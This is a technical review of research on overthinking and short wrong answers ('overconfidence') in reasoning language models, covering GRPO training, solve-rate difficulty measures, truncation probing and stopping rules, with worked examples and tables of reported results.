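# Overthinking and Overconfidence in Large Reasoning Models

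## Reasoning models, answer length and problem difficulty

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach well known. On easy problems, these models often keep reasoning after it has stopped improving the answer, which researchers call overthinking. On problems that a model cannot solve, some researchers find that its wrong answers are shorter than its answers to slightly easier problems. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, call these short wrong answers overconfidence and suspect that they limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

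Much of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters working on mathematics. These are small by current standards, but researchers can sample them many times and check the answers with a program.

### What a model writes before it answers

Language models produce text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The text before the final answer is called the reasoning trace, and its length is measured in tokens. The prompt usually asks for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, as in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it built its model. In one trace printed there, the task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges the result into a fourth-degree equation, and then breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." before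 returning to the original equation. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), many traces follow a similar course, in which the model restates the problem, breaks it into parts, and reconsiders repeatedly before settling on an answer.

Hu and colleagues collect several findings against reading a trace as a transcript of the model's thought. Final answers sometimes contradict the trace above them, and models often leave out cues that demonstrably changed their answers. Trace length is therefore a reliable measure of how much text a model produced, but a rather indirect measure of its effort or confidence.

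That text takes time to generate, because a model produces tokens one after another, and it costs money, because providers charge by the token. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) priced several models at commercial rates, sampling five answers per problem and taking the majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.4% at its high reasoning setting for $2.40, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, scored 94.5% for $0.34. The two models differ in size, so the cost gap reflects price per token as well as length. GPT-OSS-20B also gained less from each increase in reasoning. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 91.4% between the low and medium settings, but by only another 0.6 points at the high one. Long reasoning can still be worth paying for on harder problems.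 On AIME 2025, a hard competition for secondary-school students, the high setting scored 93.3%, while the weakest option in the same pool scored about 40%.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics and code, a simple program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against test cases. DeepSeek trained its first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. It did not reward length or any particular way of reasoning. The traces still grew to hundreds and thousands of tokens, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training for correctness can thus produce long traces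 without a reward for length, which is one reason to look for the origin of both overthinking and overconfidence in training.

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the method on which Xia and colleagues also build. For each problem the model produces a group of rollouts, each of them one complete attempt; DeepSeek sampled 16 per problem, Xia and colleagues 10. Every rollout i receives a reward $r_i$, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

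$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely, and further terms in the method limit how far one step can move the model.

For example, if two rollouts in a group of ten are correct (reward 1) and eight are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.2. The squared deviations are 0.64 for each correct rollout and 0.04 for each wrong one, so their average is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16, and the standard deviation is 0.4. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. This calculation uses the formula in *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which averages the squared deviations over all G rollouts. Some software divides by G − 1 instead,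 which would give about +1.90 and −0.47.

If eight of the ten were correct, the same arithmetic would give +0.5 for a correct rollout and −2 for a wrong one. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem, and discourages a rare mistake on an easy one just as strongly. The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so when a trace starts well and goes wrong near the end, training discourages the good beginning along with the bad ending. The formula uses only differences within the group, so correctness rewards provide no training signal when every rollout is wrong.

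Every such run also needs a token cap, the length at which the software cuts off a rollout. DeepSeek set it at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 afterwards, and both accuracy and answer length jumped when the cap increased. Xia and colleagues trained with a cap of 12,800 tokens. A rollout that hits the cap usually has no final answer yet, so the checker marks it wrong.

A cap on output length complicates measurements of answer length on hard problems. The average can't exceed the cap, so a low cap flattens the curve where answers are longest. It can also cut off answers that would have been correct if the model had been allowed to continue. These count as failures, and they are always long because they reach the cap. The two effects don't necessarily cancel out.

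### Solve rate as a measure of difficulty

Studies that relate answer length to problem difficulty usually measure difficulty by solve rate, the share of a model's rollouts on a problem that are correct. Lugoloobi and colleagues use the solve rate over K rollouts to estimate the probability that an answer sampled from the model is correct. Xia and colleagues draw ten rollouts per problem and group problems by solve rate in steps of 0.2, from 0 to 1. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, also draw ten, and label a problem easy if all are right, hard if all are wrong and medium otherwise.

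An unsolved problem here is a well-posed problem that a given model gets wrong in every sampled rollout. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. That chance is 59% with five rollouts, the number Lugoloobi and colleagues were limited to for GPT-OSS-20B, and 0.5% with the fifty they used for smaller models. A group of problems labeled "unsolved" after ten rollouts will therefore include some that the model can occasionally solve.

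The solve rate also depends on both the model and the problem. Su and colleagues ran two models of 1.5 billion parameters, a small DeepSeek-R1 distillation and DeepScaleR, on the same 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. DeepScaleR solved 5,354 of them in all ten attempts, and the distilled model solved 3,489. DeepScaleR failed all ten attempts on 722 problems and the distilled model on 889, and each failed every time on some problems that the other solved at least once. No single ranking of the problems from easy to hard would fit both models, even though they are similar in size.

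*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures a problem's difficulty as the share of models in a reference set that answer it wrongly, and notes that even this pooled measure depends on which models are in the set.

Human ratings are also an unreliable guide to how difficult a problem is for a model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares difficulty estimated from language models' results with several human-based measures, and finds little or no positive correlation on most datasets. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, model accuracy generally rises with the number of correct human judgments, so the two kinds of difficulty are related. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong, while Llama 3 8B Instruct solved about 10%.

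The meaning of a length curve depends on how difficulty is measured. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's success on about 4,000 American school competition problems with difficulty scores computed from student results. The model wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it reliably solved them, and this tendency grew stronger at higher reasoning settings. A long answer to a problem with a solve rate of 1 may therefore reflect features that make the problem look hard to people, and its length would look proportionate if plotted against human difficulty.

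### Unsolved problems and ill-posed ones

A defective question can also cause a solve rate of zero. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) defines a missing-premise problem as one that looks like a standard reasoning problem but lacks information needed for a unique answer. The right response is to ask for the missing information, answer conditionally or decline. An unsolved problem, by contrast, has a correct answer that the model does not find. A wrong entry in the answer key would also produce a zero, and the solve rate alone cannot distinguish these cases.

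Ill-posed questions need to be separated from other unsolved problems because length seems to behave differently on them. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable questions, and puts the probability that traces are longer on the unanswerable ones at 85%, which is only suggestive. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which models noticed the missing premise early and then repeatedly guessed at what the user had meant. If that is typical, including ill-posed questions in a group of unsolved problems would raise the group's average length and could hide a tendency to answer the others briefly.

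Training can also affect responses to missing-premise and answerable questions differently. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models trained on missing-premise questions to learn when to decline wrote shorter responses to 450 answerable competition mathematics problems than they had before training, and solved a slightly larger share of them within eight attempts.

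### What "long" and "short" mean in the two patterns

Overthinking is reasoning past the point at which it improves the answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes it as spending tokens that yield marginal or no gains in performance. Other writers, including Hu and colleagues, also count cases where the extra reasoning makes the answer worse. An answer is too long if it is longer than its problem needs, even if it is shorter than the answers to harder problems. In Su and colleagues' data, a model gives its shortest answers to the problems it always solves.

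Xia and colleagues call a model overconfident when its wrong answers to problems it never solves are shorter than its answers to slightly easier ones. On their scale, answers are shorter on average at a solve rate of 0 than at 0.2. "Short" is again relative, and a trace of several thousand tokens can qualify.

A single curve of answer length against problem difficulty can show both overthinking and overconfidence. Suppose a model averages 2,000 tokens on problems it always solves, 9,000 on problems it solves one time in five, and 7,000 on problems it never solves. If 500 tokens would have been enough for the easy problems, the model overthinks them, even though its answers to them are the shortest. Its 7,000-token failures count as overconfidence, even though they are more than three times as long as its easy answers.

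The two claims need different evidence. To show overthinking, a researcher has to compare an answer with a shorter one that the model could have given to the same problem, either by cutting traces short or by comparing rollouts of different lengths. To show overconfidence, a researcher compares different groups of problems. Counting tokens is enough for this, but the groups may differ in more than difficulty. For instance, almost any solver might give a short, incorrect response to a problem with an obvious wrong answer.

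Underthinking, which partly overlaps with overconfidence, is any case of too little useful reasoning on a hard problem. Work by He and colleagues applies the term to models that abandon promising solution paths too early. The resulting trace can still be very long if the model keeps dropping one idea for another.

The word "overconfidence" can also be confused with miscalibration, a mismatch between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. A model that expresses 90% confidence in a set of answers but gets only 30% of them right is miscalibrated, regardless of how long the answers are. Testing for miscalibration requires comparing results with a measure of confidence, such as a stated probability, which a token count does not provide. Xia and colleagues infer confidence from length, and their term assumes that this inference is correct. Su and colleagues, who found irregular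 lengths on hard problems, allow that the model may be unjustifiably confident, but also that it may simply lack the knowledge to complete a longer attempt.

### The proposed account

Xia and colleagues propose that reasoning models overestimate their ability on problems they can't solve, so they stop exploring early and give short, wrong answers. In their account, this lack of exploration lowers accuracy, so training that rewards longer answers on hard problems should raise it.

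The paper says only that the short answers "may contribute" to weaker performance. This caution is justified because the explanation depends on several claims that could fail separately. The drop in answer length on unsolved problems must persist with more rollouts, a higher token cap and defective questions removed. It must also result from misplaced confidence, rather than from the model running out of approaches, which could make it stop at the same point.

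Longer attempts must also sometimes solve problems that shorter ones fail. If a model never solves a problem however much it writes, extra length only uses more compute. If a training method lengthens answers to hard problems, shortens answers to easy ones and improves overall accuracy, the improvement must come from the lengthening.

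## Redundant reasoning on easy problems

Early studies of overthinking found the first correct answer in a reasoning trace and treated the text after it as redundant. More recent studies cut the trace at many points and make the model answer from each shortened version.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. They used another language model to split each response into "solutions", stretches of text that each state an answer. When they asked QwQ for the sum of 2 and 3, it wrote 13 solutions. The first gave the right answer in 39 tokens, and the whole response ran to 901. In later solutions, QwQ counted objects, subtracted to check the result, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

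Chen and colleagues proposed two measures of this waste. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens that the model needs to reach its first correct answer, averaged over problems. A response with no correct answer scores zero. For the sum above, the model reached its first correct answer in 39 of 901 tokens, or 4.3%. Process efficiency is a looser measure that counts the tokens in every solution that tries a new strategy. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, and the first solution using each strategy contributed to a total of 323 tokens, or 35.8%.

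On ASDIV, a set of elementary-school word problems, outcome efficiency was 41.9% for QwQ and 45.9% for DeepSeek-R1. It was higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, at 52.3% and 51.0%. In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct.

Both models also wrote slightly more solutions on the easier set, averaging 3.5 against 3.2 for QwQ and 4.5 against 4.3 for DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K, which lies between the two sets in difficulty, doesn't fit the trend for QwQ, which averaged 3.1 solutions there. The pattern is clearer within MATH-500, where QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest. Total tokens still rose with difficulty, so the solutions to hard problems were much longer.

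These models could also have reached correct answers in fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues sampled ten QwQ responses to each problem in a training set and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest correct response to each problem averaged 1,051 tokens, and the longest averaged 2,259.

### Cutting the trace short

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, ran a similar search on newer and smaller models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They split MATH-500 traces at line breaks and looked for the first step that contained the correct answer. In one example, the model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. In all three models, more than half of the correct responses continued past that step, and Qwen3-8B did little better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

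Finding the answer in the text has an obvious weakness, which is that a number can turn up before the model has any good reason to prefer it. Truncation probing avoids this by making the model commit to an answer. The fullest version is by Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, and works as follows:

1. The model solves a problem in the normal way, and the researchers keep its trace.
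2. They divide the trace at blank lines and merge short neighbours, aiming for steps of about 256 tokens.
3. At each boundary, including the very start and the very end, they drop the rest of the trace, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and sample 16 answers. P(k) is the share of correct answers when the model keeps the first k steps.
4. They find the earliest k at which P(k) reaches its highest value, and call it k*.

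Two measures follow, the overthinking ratio (OR) and the accuracy degradation (AD):

$$OR = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad AD = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

where L(k) is the number of tokens in the first k steps and n is the number of steps in the whole trace. The first gives the share of tokens that come after the best stopping point, and the second gives the accuracy that the model loses by going on to the end.

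Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trace of 2,000 tokens gives these results:

| Tokens kept | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 16 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 |

The trace first reaches its highest score, 15 out of 16, at 800 tokens. The overthinking ratio is 1 − 800/2,000 = 60%, and the accuracy degradation is 15/16 − 12/16 = 18.75 percentage points. If the final score had also been 15, the ratio would still be 60% but the degradation would be zero.

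Guan and colleagues measured overthinking in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, sampling 16 traces for each of 963 questions. The average overthinking ratio was 64.3%, ranging from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The average accuracy degradation was 9.03 points. Most of the later steps changed nothing. Among the steps that did change something, the ratio of losses to gains rose as the traces went on.

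The table gives averages over the six models. The AIME set combines problems from three years of the competition, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with no reasoning | Tokens in trace | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.6% | 69.1% | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.83 |
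| AIME | 67.2% | 13.1% | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.2% | 37.0% | 5,668 | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1% | 25.8% | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.42 |

Both measures are probably too high, because the best point is the highest of many noisy estimates and so partly reflects luck. When Guan and colleagues recomputed the results with only 4 answers per cut, the ratio rose to 74.7% and the degradation to 11.07 points. With 12 answers, they were 66.2% and 9.34 points. Both were still falling at 16, and more answers would presumably lower them further.

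If a model never answers correctly from any part of a trace, P(k) is zero throughout, so its earliest maximum is at the start and the overthinking ratio is 100%. Guan and colleagues include such traces in their averages, so some of the redundancy they measure on hard benchmarks is failure to solve the problem.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) compared each trial answer with the model's own final answer instead of the answer key. In five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, 41–52% of tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one. The final answer can be wrong, so the result measures stability rather than correctness. It may also overstate the waste, because a model can reach its final answer, abandon it, and return to it after useful work.

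The models largely overlap with those Guan and colleagues studied, so differences in definitions probably explain much of the gap between their 64.3% and this 41–52%. "About half" is a reasonable summary for models of this size, though the true share could be considerably higher or lower.

### When further reasoning spoils a right answer

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separate verbose overthinking, where the model keeps a right answer but continues writing, from harmful overthinking, where it reaches a right answer but ends on a wrong one. They too cut reasoning traces at every step and force the model to answer. Most of their models work with both images and text. In one example, the model must say which species in a food web would decline if gulls disappeared. It first answers krill, which is correct, but later switches to herring, even though its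 own explanation says that herring would increase.

On average, 10.1% of the multimodal models' traces were harmful in this sense. The rates were higher for two models tested only on text. Qwen3 lost a right answer on 22.1% of GPQA questions and InternS1 on 20.3%, and both lost one on 33.3% of AIME 2025 problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 33.3% figure is rough.

The AIME result is much larger than the 4.88 points that Guan and colleagues report, at least partly because the methods differ. Caldarella and colleagues count a trace as having reached the right answer if any trial answer in it is correct. A model that switches between the options of a multiple-choice question will often name the right one without having solved the problem. Guan and colleagues require the answer to stay correct across 16 samples.

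Caldarella and colleagues argue that lucky guessing should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. Among problems that their multimodal models solved at some point, they found the opposite (11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on free-form ones). But Guan and colleagues found the largest loss on GPQA, which is multiple-choice. The rate of real reversals is still uncertain, though it is evidently low on MATH-500, where Guan and colleagues measured a loss of 1.83 points before any correction for luck.

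Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping traces early lowered accuracy and raised the reported harmful rate, although it should prevent some reversals if long traces cause them. They ended each trace once the trial answer had stayed the same for K consecutive steps. With K = 5, average length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the reported harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. With K = 2, accuracy was 63.2% and the harmful rate was 14.1%.

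The size of that rise is doubtful. By the paper's definitions, accuracy and the harmful rate should add up to the share of traces that contain a right answer. Cutting traces short cannot increase that share, yet the sum rises from 76.6% without early stopping to 82.7% with K = 5. The drop in accuracy is more reliable evidence, and it shows that early stopping lost more right answers than it saved.

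The work of Min and colleagues suggests why. They tested two common stopping rules on complete traces from their five models. One rule stops when the model assigns high probability to its trial answer, the other when three trial answers in a row agree. When the first rule would first have stopped the model, the answer was wrong 44% of the time, and in 42% of those cases the model later corrected itself. For the second rule, the figures were 64% and 55%. Together, these figures imply that roughly a fifth of stops under the first rule and a third under the second would have kept the model from reaching a right answer.

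A more cautious rule from Min and colleagues did better. It stopped the reasoning only when a small trained model detected that a step merely repeated the one before it and the trial answer was also stable and confident. This saved 26.2% of tokens on average, with no loss of accuracy. This is a firmer estimate of the waste than the 41–52% because the rule doesn't require seeing the end of the trace, but the figure also depends on how cautious the rule is.

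### Ignoring a correct solution

In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) tested whether models stop reasoning once they have a full, correct solution. They used problems from the 2024 AIME and three models, with 1.5, 7 and 70 billion parameters. They cut each trace at words such as "Wait", inserted the correct solution and its answer as if the model had written them, and let the model continue.

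The models often wrote thousands more tokens after receiving the inserted solution, and they frequently doubted or discarded it. On one problem, a model took nearly 3,000 tokens to accept the correct answer of 315 that it had been given, and did so only "given the time I have". The researchers saw only two cases in which a model consistently accepted the inserted solution from some point in its trace onwards.

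This is a small, preliminary study on hard problems, and it gives no overall rejection rate. It also lacks an obvious control, inserting wrong solutions in the same way. A model that accepted whatever appeared in its trace would do very well on the existing test but very badly on the control. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell a failure to recognise correct reasoning from a general habit of checking. The experiment does show that a model can have a correct answer in its trace without accepting it, which is a reason to doubt measures that treat the answer's first appearance as the end of useful work.

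### Redundant only in hindsight

All the measures of redundancy above, except Min and colleagues' cautious stopping rule, use information the model does not have while it is writing. In the invented example, the best stopping point was at 800 tokens, but finding it required the answer key and the rest of the trace.

Guan and colleagues calculated how many tokens an ideal stopping rule with access to their measurements would need to match the accuracy of full reasoning. A rule that sets a separate stopping point for each trace would need only 14.2% of the tokens. A rule that sets one limit per question would need 35.0%, and one that only switches reasoning on or off for each question would need 71.4%. The differences are large because traces vary so much. The overthinking ratios of two traces from the same model on the same question differed by 20 points on average. The three published stopping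 methods they adapted all fell short of the corresponding ideal.

These measures can make worthwhile checking look wasteful. Suppose a model spends 300 tokens checking each of ten answers and finds one mistake. Judged separately, nine of the checks are redundant, and the model appears to have wasted 2,700 tokens. But it could not have known which nine to skip. Chen and colleagues' results leave some room for useful checks of this kind, since in up to 8% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was wrong and a later one was right. Still, even one check is hard to justify for 2 + 3, let alone 13 solutions.

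Huang and colleagues argue that models have the information they need to decide when to stop reasoning, but that ordinary sampling hides it. Their search keeps several partial reasoning traces and extends those with the highest average probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model using this search reached 92% accuracy with 2,609 tokens per response, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens under ordinary sampling. When the search was wide enough, the marker that ends the reasoning also ranked first among the possible next tokens when it appeared.

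This is decent evidence that the model can produce shorter, better traces and tends to score them highly. It is weaker evidence that the model can detect when to stop, because the search compares several continuations at every token and a normal response follows only one. The baseline may also have been unusually poor. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, while Guan and colleagues used 0.6 for what appears to be the same model.

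### Easy problems compared with hard ones

The share of redundant text is higher on easy problems. Guan and colleagues found that all six models had a higher overthinking ratio on MATH-500 than on AIME, averaging 78.8% and 57.2% respectively. The true difference may be larger, because traces that never yield a correct answer count as fully redundant, and these are presumably more common on AIME. The ratio is probably higher on MATH-500 because the models need little reasoning there. They answer 69.1% of its problems correctly without any, so on many problems the best stopping point is at or near the start.

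In absolute terms, the harder problems have more redundant tokens. Multiplying average trace length by the average ratio gives a rough estimate of 2,900 redundant tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 7,500 on AIME. The AIME figure includes failures, but they would have to account for most of it to close the gap. Cutting redundant reasoning may therefore save as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones.

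The same contrast appears when researchers switch reasoning off altogether. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* compares Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model than most of those above, with and without reasoning. On first-grade word problems, reasoning raised the average response length from 47 to 320 words and accuracy from 97.4% to 100%. On GSM8K, the model solved three quarters of the problems without reasoning, and turning it on added about 900 words to the average response and nearly 17 points of accuracy.

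By contrast, Min and colleagues' cautious stopping rule saved a larger share of tokens on OlympiadBench than on MATH-500 for all three models they report in detail, although OlympiadBench is clearly harder. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the savings were 43.2% and 38.6%. However, the rule detects repetition and has a fallback that can end a trace when the model is stuck in a loop. A model can repeat itself because it has finished or because it is stuck, and both are likely to be common on OlympiadBench, where the 7-billion-parameter model solves 57.6% of the problems.

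Redundant reasoning appears at every difficulty level tested in these studies, and it takes up the largest share of the trace on easy problems. But the studies group problems by benchmark, school grade or human-assigned difficulty level, not by how often the model solves each problem. A given model always solves some AIME problems and never solves some from MATH-500, even though AIME is the harder benchmark.

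## Answer length on problems the model fails

Two studies plot answer length against how often the model itself solves a problem, the comparison needed for a claim of overconfidence. In both, average length rises as problems get harder and then drops on problems the model never solves.

### The drop at a solve rate of zero

Xia and colleagues ran reasoning models of different sizes on a validation set, with ten rollouts per problem. Answers were clearly shorter at a solve rate of 0 than at 0.2. From 0.2 upwards, they became shorter as problems became easier, so the longest answers were for problems that the models solved only occasionally.

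The size and reliability of the drop are hard to judge because the text omits the name of the validation set, the averages in tokens, and the number of problems in each group. Ten rollouts also give solve rates in tenths, but the plot has six groups in steps of 0.2, and it is unclear from the text where a problem solved once in ten tries belongs. If such problems are in the lowest group, that group isn't limited to unsolved problems.

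Su and colleagues had reported the same shape in more detail in 2025. They tested DeepScaleR and the small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K and MATH, with a cap of 8,000 tokens. Three of the four resulting curves bend in the same way. The exception is the distilled model on GSM8K, where even the wrong answers average only 842 tokens. Perplexity, a rough gauge of how confident a model is in its own text, bends like this in only one of the four cases.

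### Wrong answers are still the long ones

The phrase "short but incorrect" could suggest that these models usually fail by stopping early. Su and colleagues' averages show the opposite:

| Model and problem set | Tokens in right answers | Tokens in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| Distilled model, GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| Distilled model, MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |

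They also sorted problems into three broad groups, and the problems that a model never solved received the longest answers of the three.

This is compatible with the bend, because the middle group covers every solve rate from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose a model averages 7,000 tokens on 20 problems with a solve rate of 0.2, and 4,000 tokens on 80 problems with a solve rate of 0.8. The middle group then averages 4,600 tokens. If the model's answers to unsolved problems average 6,000 tokens, they are the longest of the three groups but still 1,000 tokens shorter than its answers at a solve rate of 0.2. Answer length dips when the solve rate reaches zero, but it is high throughout that end of the curve.

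Wrong answers also tend to be longer than right ones to the same problem. Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each problem by length. Accuracy peaked between the shortest and the fourth-shortest answer, depending on the model and problem set, then declined. The cap accounts for some of the decline, since the longest answers are most likely to reach it. But *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) excluded unfinished answers, split questions into three equal groups by success rate, and still found that wrong answers were typically longer within each group. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports longer wrong answers for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS on AIME 2024 and MATH-500.

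That tendency makes the drop at zero more surprising. At a solve rate of 0.2, a fifth of the answers are right and should pull the average length down, while at 0 there are none to do so. Plotting only wrong answers would be a fairer comparison, and would show a larger drop if the tendency holds on hard problems.

### Problems that only one model fails

Su and colleagues used the differences between their two models to test whether a model's answers get longer when a problem is harder for it. Among problems that a model always solves, its answers are longer on the harder ones, as expected. DeepScaleR averages 1,691 tokens on MATH problems that both models always solve, and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaleR always solves. The distilled model averages 2,323 tokens on the shared problems and 3,126 on those that only it always solves.

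On unsolved problems the pattern breaks down. These are the averages on MATH:

| Problems | DeepScaleR (tokens) | Distilled model (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model ever solves | 5,846 | 6,500 |
| Only DeepScaleR never solves | 5,240 | 5,412 |
| Only the distilled model never solves | 6,646 | 7,387 |

If answers got longer as problems got harder, each model would write more on problems that neither solves than on problems that only the other model fails. The distilled model does, writing 6,500 tokens on problems that neither solves and 5,412 on those that only DeepScaleR fails. DeepScaleR writes less on problems that neither solves (5,846 tokens) than on those that only the distilled model fails (6,646). Su and colleagues conclude that models don't consistently recognise increased difficulty once problems exceed their ability.

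Another possible reading of the table is that answer length depends more on the problem than on which model fails it. Both models write least on the problems that only DeepScaleR fails, and most on the problems that only the distilled model fails. On the problems that only DeepScaleR fails, the distilled model's answers are about as short as DeepScaleR's, although it solves each of those problems at least once. This is hard to explain if short answers come from a model misjudging its own ability. However, the pattern doesn't hold on GSM8K, where DeepScaleR writes most on the problems that only it fails and the distilled model's differences in length aren't statistically significant.

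The distilled model's average of 7,387 tokens is also very close to the cap. If the answers it finished averaged 5,000 tokens, about four fifths of all its answers to these problems would have hit the cap. It may have failed many of the problems because it ran out of tokens.

The averages published by Su and colleagues also allow a rough comparison, which they don't make, between a model's wrong answers to problems it never solves and its wrong answers to problems it sometimes solves. DeepScaleR averages at most 5,846 tokens on MATH problems it never solves, but 6,106 across all its wrong answers. Its wrong answers to problems it sometimes solves must therefore average more than 6,106, so its answers are still shorter on the problems it never solves when only wrong answers are compared. The distilled model's wrong answers are probably longer on the problems it never solves. The sizes of the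 groups imply an average of more than 6,660 tokens on those problems, against 6,521 for all its wrong answers, though the reported spread around the second figure (433 tokens) is larger than the gap. Its curve still bends, so its longest answers presumably fall within a narrow range of low solve rates.

### Long failures that keep changing course

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics and science questions. Wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between lines of thought. Two conventional language models of about 70 billion parameters showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers on AIME 2024.

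To count switches, Wang and colleagues collected phrases such as "alternatively" that signal a change of approach. They used a language model to find these phrases in each answer and identify which ones marked a real change. In one example, QwQ was given a problem with two equations that describe ellipses. In its first thought, it identified the ellipses and set the two expressions equal, which was a sound start. It then produced 24 more thoughts, using about 7,270 more tokens, before guessing.

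Wang and colleagues call this underthinking. For each wrong answer, they measure the share of tokens after the first correct thought, meaning one that could have led to the solution. The underthinking score is the average of these shares over all wrong answers, and an answer with no correct thought counts as zero. In the ellipse example, the first thought is correct and ends at token 411 of 7,681, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.4% on the hardest level of MATH-500, 58.8% on GPQA-Diamond and 37.0% on AIME 2024.

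By this measure, over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, but that figure may be too high. Two other reasoning models judged each thought, and a thought counted as correct if either model was fully confident that it could lead to the known answer. In a test on 55 wrong thoughts, this procedure judged 18% of them correct. If such errors were independent, an answer made up of six wrong thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one judged correct. The judging models also saw the correct answer and could solve many such problems themselves, so they may have given credit to a vague but sensible opening. The counts of tokens and switches are more reliable because they don't depend on these judgments.

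Wang and colleagues compare wrong answers with right ones without grouping problems by solve rate, so their results don't contradict the bend. A model can fail by stopping after 3,000 tokens with most of its allowance unused, or by using up its allowance on a series of abandoned ideas, dropping the twentieth after 12,000 tokens. Su and colleagues' plots are consistent with both kinds of failure, because answers to unsolved problems are scattered across the whole range of lengths, while answers to easier problems cluster at the short end.

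### Other ways to bend the curve

That scatter affects how a token cap changes average length. Suppose half of a model's answers to unsolved problems stop at 3,000 tokens and the other half would run to 15,000, while answers to problems with a solve rate of 0.2 all take 7,000. Without a cap, answers to the unsolved problems are longer on average, at 9,000 tokens. A cap of 8,000 cuts that average to 5,500, which is below 7,000, so the curve bends. A cap can have this effect when one group mixes very short answers with very long ones, but not when the two groups have similar spreads.

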